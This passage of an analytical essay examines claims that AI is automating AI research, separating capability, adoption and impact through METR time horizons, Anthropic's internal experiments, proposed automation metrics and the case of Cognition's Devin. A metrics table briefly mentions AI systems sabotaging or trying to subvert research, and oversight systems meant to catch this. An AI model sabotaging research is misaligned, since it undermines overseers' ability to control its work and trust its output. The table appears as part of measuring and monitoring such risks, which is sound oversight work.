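# Capability, adoption and impact in claims that AI is automating AI research

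## The three meanings of a claim that AI automates research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering work of building new AI systems. Leading AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use their own models for some of this work, often before releasing those models to the public. They and their staff have published many statements about how far this has gone. Some statements concern what the models can do, some how much the staff use them, and some how much faster the research goes as a result. A statement of one kind can be true while the others are false, although all three kinds are easily heard as the single claim that AI is automating AI research.

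### What the work consists of

A research project at an AI company starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. To test this, someone has to write code that assembles the data and trains a few small models on it, launch the training runs on a cluster of chips, watch for crashes and restart whatever fails. Someone then has to interpret the scores and judge whether the difference is real, whether it would hold at a hundred times the scale, and whether finding out is worth the computing time.

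*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It sorts AI research tasks by the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the experiment code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets. An earlier study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, identified six areas of work, including communicating results and studying what others have done (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). Epoch AI's later *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement).

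The division between scientists' and engineers' tasks matters because AI is not equally good at both. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude matched or outperformed skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but had large gaps in choosing goals. So a claim about "research engineering" covers the part of the job where AI is strongest, and a listener who takes it to cover all research will overestimate what is being claimed.

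### One sentence read three ways

Suppose a research director says, "AI does most of our research engineering."

In the *capability sense*, the claim is about what AI can do under stated conditions. The director means that AI would complete most of the team's engineering tasks to an acceptable standard if the team set them up properly and handed them over. Tests can support this claim, and it could be true even if the team has never used AI.

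In the *adoption sense*, the claim is about how much AI is used in actual work. For example, an AI system might have written most of a team's code last month, or fixed most of its bugs. Logs and code records can support this claim. It could be true even if the engineers spent all the time they saved checking the results.

The *impact sense* concerns how much output or progress differs from what it would be without AI. In this sense, the director means that the team would get far less done without the tools. Supporting that claim requires an account of what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, so it has to come from an experiment, a model or a guess.

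Even specialists use the word "automation" in different senses. Toner and colleagues define automated AI R&D as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, which makes impact part of the definition. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) take it to mean using AI to carry out parts of the research process, whether or not anything speeds up. A lab whose engineers route all their work through AI but gain no time would be heavily automated by the second definition and not automated at all by the first.

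### A worked example

A hypothetical lab does 1,000 hours of work a week. AI could do tasks that take up 400 of those hours, but staff use it only on tasks that take up 250, perhaps because they distrust it on the rest or because nobody has connected it to the right data. With AI, those tasks take 125 hours of staff time, including time spent checking its output. The other 750 hours of work are unchanged, so the week's work now takes 875 hours.

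The lab can now truthfully report any of the following:

- AI can do 40% of its work (400/1,000).
- AI is used on 25% of its work (250/1,000).
- The lab gets its work done 1.14 times as fast (1,000/875).

It could also truthfully report that AI doubles the speed of the tasks it is used for (250/125), which sounds the most impressive.

None of these numbers determines the others. If checking were more laborious, so that the same tasks took staff 275 hours instead of 125, the week's work would take 1,025 hours. The lab would be slightly slower than before, even though the 40% and 25% would be unchanged. If AI instead finished its 250 hours' worth of tasks with no staff time, the lab would work 1.33 times as fast (1,000/750). Even if staff handed over everything AI could do, and this also took none of their time, the figure would rise only to 1.67 (1,000/600), because 600 hours of other work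 would remain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process brings diminishing returns, because the other parts take up a growing share of the total time.

The example is simpler than a real lab in two ways. First, it keeps the list of tasks fixed, but people with a new tool often take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Second, the 1.14 figure measures how fast the staff work, not how fast the lab's AI systems improve. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation nonprofit METR, stresses that AI progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could be more than twice as productive while overall progress falls well short of doubling.

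### Slippage

*Slippage* is moving from one of these senses to another without evidence for the step. For example, someone who learns that AI can do 40% of the lab's work and concludes that the lab is 40% faster has overstated the gain nearly threefold.

Research on AI in ordinary businesses gives reasons not to infer adoption from capability, or impact from adoption. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, a 2026 position paper, lists factors that can keep a capable system from being used, including costs, access to data, governance rules, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance, and whether the output is good enough for whoever needs it next. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of usage data from ChatGPT Enterprise, warns against equating quick adoption with an immediate transformation of productivity, because firms need time to find good uses and reorganize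 work around them.

These frictions are probably weaker inside an AI company. Toner and colleagues point out that the company's researchers know their own models' strengths and weaknesses, and that the company naturally develops and tests its models on the kind of work its researchers do. This is a reason to expect adoption to follow capability quickly there, but it doesn't show how much time the researchers save.

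Confusing the three meanings can also make AI's impact seem smaller than it is. A skeptic may argue that AI cannot be speeding up research much because it cannot choose good research questions. In the invented lab, AI saves 125 of the 1,000 hours even though it cannot do 600 of them. METR (2026) made a criticism of this kind in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. Among other faults, METR found that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

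Evidence of poor impact does not rule out heavy adoption. Toner and colleagues cite a notable study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down, but the slowdown is evidence about particular developers using particular tools, and tools change fast. AI companies' heavy use of such tools is more than marketing, since participants at the workshop confirmed in private that it was real and widespread. Toner and colleagues also note that capabilities come before adoption, so usage data tends to lag behind test results. While models are improving quickly, last year's usage figures will understate what this year's models can do.

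The length of the lag between capability and adoption is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes two camps. One cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of launch as evidence that adoption can be fast. The other expects regulation, liability and slow organizational change to delay adoption however capable the systems become.

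### Measuring extent and effects separately

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, offer the fullest proposal for replacing such inferences with data. They separate the *extent* of automation from its *effects*. Extent includes both capability and adoption, since they treat test scores as early signs of what companies could automate. Effects include the pace of AI progress, which is the impact sense, and oversight, meaning people's understanding of the research process and their informed control over it. Automation could widen the gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets, for instance by producing more code than anyone can review. It could also narrow that gap if AI does some of the reviewing.

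Chan and colleagues give several reasons not to rely solely on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. Most benchmarks for AI R&D cover software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas. Real research has vaguer goals, longer timescales and messier feedback, and it requires people to coordinate across projects. Test questions can leak into training data, which inflates scores. Most benchmarks also test an AI system working alone, while labs mostly pair it with people, so scores may miss much of the system's practical value. Rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks reveal a lot about capability but cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

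Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics instead, with benchmark scores as only the first.

| Type | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on tests of AI R&D skills; results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI instructed to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in computing power needed to reach a given score |
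| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research |
| Organization | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power among activities; computing's share of R&D spending; lists of what AI systems may do without human approval |

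The metrics on the list measure adoption and oversight much better than impact. The fall in required computing power tracks AI progress directly, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish between possible causes. For example, the metric may improve when a lab's models improve because the lab bought more chips. Experiments that compare human-AI teams with people working without AI provide a proper counterfactual, but only for the tasks tested. Staff surveys rely on respondents to imagine what would have happened without AI.

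We can't infer impact from the adoption metrics either. A lab might automate nearly everything and still be held back by one activity that humans do, such as setting the direction of research. The metrics would then show high automation even though research had not sped up. If AI later took over that last activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed. I think this is the most important caveat in the paper, because it rules out any fixed relationship between how much a lab has automated and how fast it is progressing.

 

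Companies would also collect most of these data themselves, and they have conflicting incentives when reporting them. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and perhaps omit weak ones, but suggest that a company might also understate its automation for fear of government intervention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the further question of what values of these metrics would indicate too much risk. Anthropic has since reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and the company's ability to oversee AI agents, but it has not proposed values at which it would limit automation.

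### Who relies on these claims

Many forecasters expect automated AI research to speed up AI progress sharply. Forecasters usually extend a trend line, according to Epoch AI, and the available trends are those that are easy to measure. The *AI 2027* scenario, for example, extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon measures capability, so the forecast needs further assumptions to predict the pace of research.

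Investors hear adoption figures on earnings calls. Chan and colleagues cite one from a call by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Policy analysts also pay attention to the companies' own accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the publication of Anthropic's June report arguably the most important development in a month when the US government also restricted access to the company's models.

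AI labs have tied safety policies to such claims, but in different senses. As Chan and colleagues described the policies in March 2026, OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement compared a model's impact to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, while Anthropic's threshold concerned the pace of progress itself. Even with inside access, it can be hard to establish whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have less evidence, since Anthropic redacted most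 of what METR found most informative for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

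## What test results show about research work

Most of the evidence for claims about capability comes from tests, in which a developer or an outside evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks under fixed rules. Using the score to support a claim about research means assuming that real tasks resemble the test's tasks, and that the rest of research resembles the kind of task tested. The second assumption is usually weaker.

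### How METR turns test scores into hours

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a suite of tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

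p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *k* describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *k* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less, so it matters a good deal which success rate a speaker means.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

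A 27-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about 50% of the time on tasks that take people 27 hours, not that it can work alone for that long. An agent that succeeds typically takes a fraction of the time a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A lab that wants to hand over a two-hour task needs to know which group the task falls into, and it can't learn that from the time horizon.

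The people METR times also start each task without already knowing the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project would be faster, so 27 hours of test work probably corresponds to less than 27 hours of a lab researcher's work.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more at that time and relied on estimates for the others. In March, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in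 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied the assumptions about human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the trend more than these assumptions do. When METR revised its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

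Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon may be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

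### Tasks with checkable answers

METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that a program could score them. Chan et al. noted that research has vaguer goals and messier feedback. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether a piece of work was good. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

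One reason to expect this gap to persist is that the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can easily check success. Benchmarks also need answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to verify. Anyone who generalizes from such metrics to all research will tend to overestimate what AI can do.

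In its November update, METR tried to test some of the harder-to-verify work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's job. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these results show that models lag on such work, not that they have reached a fixed limit.

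*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on something closer to a whole job. The models did tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and were held to the standard Epoch expects of human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% on the grading rubric. Someone may still need to redo a research plan that meets two thirds of the requirements. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

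Naam (2026) makes a blunter version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. I would not rely on the exact multiples, because the benchmark-based estimates were converted from scores on Epoch's index into METR's hours, and the tasks that employees choose to give an AI are a peculiar sample. But METR's own findings on messy tasks also point to a gap in this direction.

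### Passing tests and being accepted

Even in software engineering, where checking is easiest, a model can pass a test without producing usable work. SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. Anthropic reports that models went from low single-digit scores to close to the maximum in two years.

Software maintainers want a fix that not only passes the tests but also follows the project's conventions and is readable to the next person. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an April summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality and breaches of convention. If that rate held generally, a model that scored 80% on SWE-bench would produce acceptable fixes for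 about 40% of the bugs. Maintainers reject some human contributions too, so the 40% figure alone would understate how well the model compares with a human engineer.

Models have improved since then. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by the middle of 2026, though not all staff agreed. Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. The rejection rate is probably lower now, but the opinions of Anthropic's staff and the judgments of its own model are weak evidence compared with a new review by the maintainers.

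### Three experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes three experiments that come closer to research than bug fixing does.

In the simplest test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

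A 52x speedup means that the finished code takes less than 2% of the original running time, so the original must have had a lot of waste. A lab's real training code is unlikely to have nearly as much, since engineers have already worked hard to make expensive chips run efficiently. Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. The experiment is better evidence of how models compare with one another and with people on the same code. In under a year, Claude went from a little below what a researcher could do in a working day to far above it.

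The second experiment tested judgment. Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

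Anthropic chose the moments behind the 64% figure because the researcher had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers overall. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions were like those in one set or the other, more than two thirds would have to be mistakes like those in the first set for the judge to prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time.

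Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased. The result suggests that the judge did not simply favor Claude's suggestions, since it would then have favored them in the second set too. But with 129 moments, chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points in either direction. Nobody carried out the suggested steps, so the judge was comparing a real decision with a hypothetical one. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at spotting a way around a researcher's mistakes, which could help a researcher who can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

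In the third experiment, Claude-powered agents took on a whole project. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question that matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Performance had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

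share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Anthropic reported that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, and shared findings with one another.

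This is the strongest of the three results because the agents went through most of the steps of a research project without help. The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because two researchers working ordinary hours for a week would put in about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total, and two people are a small sample. More importantly, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Much of the difficulty of research lies in turning a problem into one that has a numerical score. Once that is done, agents can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score. The agents' method did very well on the problem as posed, but it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and did not solve the problem that motivated the work.

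### Judging research proposals

In all three experiments, people had already decided what was worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could help with that decision. In its benchmark, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred.

To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to questions drawn mostly from human-written proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time.

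The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human judges 60% of the time at its maximum reasoning effort, but only 48% at low effort. Guessing would give 50% on average, and usually between 40% and 60% with 92 pairs, so every other model, including Claude Opus 5, one of the newest tested, was indistinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the human judges had been told not to focus on.

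This result counts against AI's research judgment only as far as the answer key can be trusted. The key records which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that the models used little text for reasoning and could not search the web.

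These are good reasons not to conclude that models have bad taste in research, but they are not evidence of good taste. Models from the same generation as those that saturated the coding benchmark SWE-bench still could not reliably tell which of two proposals an expert would strongly prefer. A model's skill at carrying out research therefore does not show that it is good at choosing what to research.

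### What successes and failures establish

A successful test shows that an AI system can do a kind of task under stated conditions, including the instructions, tools, budget and scoring method. These results are useful because it was previously reasonable to doubt that an AI system could take a research problem from hypothesis to finished experiment.

In its summary of a prerelease evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It cited mainly a test of training a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. It separately judged, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI R&D. For a broader view, it referred readers to its assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

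Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. When METR moved its evaluations to different software, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 model on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, partly because o3 seems to have performed slightly better in the old setup. The way human attempts are scored can also make AI look weaker than it is. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

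Saturation is a more serious source of underestimates. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, an evaluator needs tasks that the model cannot do. By early 2026, METR was running short of such tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR said only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

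Cotra (2026) argued in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the measured horizon had become too pessimistic, because agents in February had done better than a naive reading of their horizons would have suggested. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that by the end of the year the true horizon on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR reported a much lower figure of 27 hours in November, but it used a different set of tasks, so the result does not settle whether the guess was right.

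Harder tests would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Harder tests also go out of date quickly. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a new suite that can measure models with four times the current horizon will last about seven months.

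## Products launched as "AI engineers" and "AI scientists"

Most people hear about a system's test scores through a product launch, and some companies launch their products under a job title. The title "AI software engineer" implies a claim about capability, that the system can do the whole job. Besides writing code, engineers find out what their colleagues need, talk them out of bad ideas and respond when something breaks at night. The title also implies a claim about adoption, that companies take the system on much as they would hire a person, and a claim about impact, that a team with the system gets an extra engineer's worth of work done or can manage with one engineer fewer. On launch day, the company usually has evidence only that the system has done some of the job's tasks at least once, which supports just part of the capability claim.

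### Devin, "the first AI software engineer"

In March 2024, the startup Cognition launched Devin, an AI agent with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. A user describes a task, and Devin works through it step by step. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), Cognition's chief executive, Wu, called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". The sign-up section was headed "Hire Devin". The same day, SiliconANGLE wrote in *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024) that Devin could carry out entire jobs on its own rather than just assisting a human coder.

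Cognition's main quantitative evidence was Devin's score on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the benchmark, about seven times the previous best of 1.96%. Models that were told which files to edit, which Devin was not, had reached 4.80%. Devin still failed on about six issues out of seven, even though fixing bugs is a part of an engineer's job that suits AI unusually well.

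The rest of the evidence was video demonstrations in which Devin built and deployed a small website, fixed bugs in an open-source project, and set up the fine-tuning of a language model from a link to a research repository. Wu presented the last of these as Devin training "its own AI models", but following a published recipe is a small part of AI R&D. A demonstration shows that a system has done something once. It does not show how often the system fails, and Wu did not say how many attempts each video took. A system that succeeds at one task in seven will still produce about three good videos from 20 attempts.

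Cognition also suggested that people were already paying for Devin to do an engineer's work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, a skeptical article from the week of the launch, quotes the company's statement that Devin had passed engineering interviews at leading AI companies and completed real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Carl Brown, a software engineer, published a rebuttal of Cognition's video of Devin working on an Upwork job, which ITPro later covered. Devin wrote code in the video, but the client had advertised a different job, which was to provide instructions for setting up some software. Brown also found that some of the errors Devin fixed were in files that did not exist in the client's repository, so Devin had probably introduced those errors itself.

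### What independent testers found

Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024, at $500 a month. An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI tried it on ten tasks in the company's chat application and described the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully succeeded at the simplest task and partly succeeded at another, for $212 in credits.

In a longer test, the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks, which included starting new projects, doing research and modifying existing code. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reported 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results. The 15% success rate is close to Devin's benchmark score at launch, probably by coincidence, since the tasks were different and the product had changed. With only 20 tasks, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 38%.

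The team found the failures less frustrating than the time they spent trying to salvage them. Devin sometimes pressed on for days with tasks that were impossible, and the team could see no pattern that would have told them in advance which tasks would work. This matters because of a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose an engineer could do a task in *t* hours, needs *c* hours to brief the agent and check its work, and does the task herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then delegating takes her on average

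c + (1 − p) × t

hours. This is less than *t* only if *c* is less than *p* × *t*. At a 15% success rate, delegating a two-hour task saves time only if briefing and checking take less than 18 minutes. An engineer who could pick out the tasks that suit the agent would face a much higher *p*, so an unreliable agent can still be useful if its failures are predictable. Devin's weren't.

In the longer term, Cognition responded by changing what it said Devin was for. Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's May funding round, describes how Cognition came to present Devin as a tool for the tedious jobs that programmers dislike, rather than as a replacement for programmers. Cognition has softened its claim about Devin's impact but kept its claim about capability. Its home page still calls Devin "the first autonomous software engineer", while adding that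 the company does not aim to replace meaningful work.

### Devin in late 2026

The tests of 2024 and early 2025 are weak evidence about today's Devin, because the underlying models have improved enormously. Customers' spending and use are better evidence. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $492 million in May and almost $900 million in early September. Cognition (2026) reported that by December 3 it had passed $1.4 billion, and that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had risen 95% since September. A merged pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that has been accepted, so this figure counts work that passed whatever review the customer required.

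These figures show that companies pay for Devin and accept a growing amount of its code. They don't measure how many of Devin's attempts fail or what fraction of a customer's engineering work it does. Some of the revenue may also come from products other than an autonomous engineer. Huxiu reports that Cognition more than doubled its annualized revenue when it bought Windsurf, a code editor in which human developers stay in control. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports that the company is burning through cash, so it may be earning some of this revenue by selling its product for less than it costs to provide.

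Outsiders can't easily estimate the missing denominator. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, found that only two of the 1,805 recent public pull requests it sampled came from Devin. But the sample leaves out private repositories, where large companies keep most of their code, so it probably greatly understates Devin's use.

Cognition also says that the bank Citi has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30%. The first number measures access, so it would include both an engineer who opens Devin once a month and one who delegates half their work to it. The consulting firm McKinsey, which has an alliance with Cognition to sell Devin, acknowledges the difference between access and use. Dina (2026), in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*, quotes McKinsey as calling it "a completely different thing to scale it across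 2,000 developers". McKinsey earns money from helping companies with that difficulty.

The 30% saving is closer to evidence of impact. If Citi's vendor spending includes outside programmers, Devin may have replaced some of their work, as the original title implied. But spending could have fallen for other reasons, and the saving does not show whether Citi now produces more or better software than it would have without Devin. The most dramatic figure in the announcement is one engineer's impression of being at least 10 to 15 times as productive.

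Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, reports that the company's newest agents can oversee software projects for days or weeks. Cognition now describes its product more broadly, as "a team of coworkers". It gives examples of success, such as bots that keep a company's Android apps in step with its iPhone apps, but, as in 2024, no failure rate.

### The factoring record

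In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, used Devin in a project far harder than anything in the launch videos. Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old cryptography challenge, into its two prime factors. The previous record in the series, RSA-250, was set in 2020.

At first it was unclear whether AI had played a part. Lu announced the result on social media and attributed it to "good old paper and pencil", apparently as a joke, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI. Anyone can check the factors with one division, but no one can tell from the factors alone who or what found them.

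Lu published a technical account on September 9. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a summary by kjfriedo, reports that Lu used the general number field sieve, a well-known method, and existing open-source software. In its three main stages, the method chooses a pair of polynomials suited to the number being factored, searches huge numbers of integers for useful arithmetic relations, and combines those relations by solving an enormous system of equations. The second stage, called sieving, took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 days of GPU time. Devin agents helped write and optimize code to run the most demanding stages on GPUs, and also helped tune the settings and organize the runs. Lu estimated that the sieving cost about a tenth as much as with the best publicly known approach, and that the whole computation would have cost about $414,000 at market prices.

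Lu's result is good evidence that Devin can contribute to difficult performance engineering, which AI labs also need. In that respect, the 2024 launch looks less far-fetched than it did to the testers at Answer.AI. But Lu chose the problem and the method, and had experience in the field, having found a factor of another very large number in 2019. The result therefore shows what an expert can do with Devin, but not that Devin can do such work without one, which the title "autonomous software engineer" suggests.

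Devin's contribution is also hard to measure. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should need roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". Perhaps the record stood for six years partly because few people wanted to spend the money. The tenfold saving reflects modern GPUs, Lu's expertise and Devin's code, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

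The record lasted 16 days. Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, reports factoring a larger challenge number with Claude on September 19 in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, more than twice Lu's computing time. Two records in quick succession with different AI systems make it more likely that agents lowered the barrier. The records are not quite independent, though, since Weis's ten days would have begun at about the time Lu published the method.

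### OpenAI's research intern

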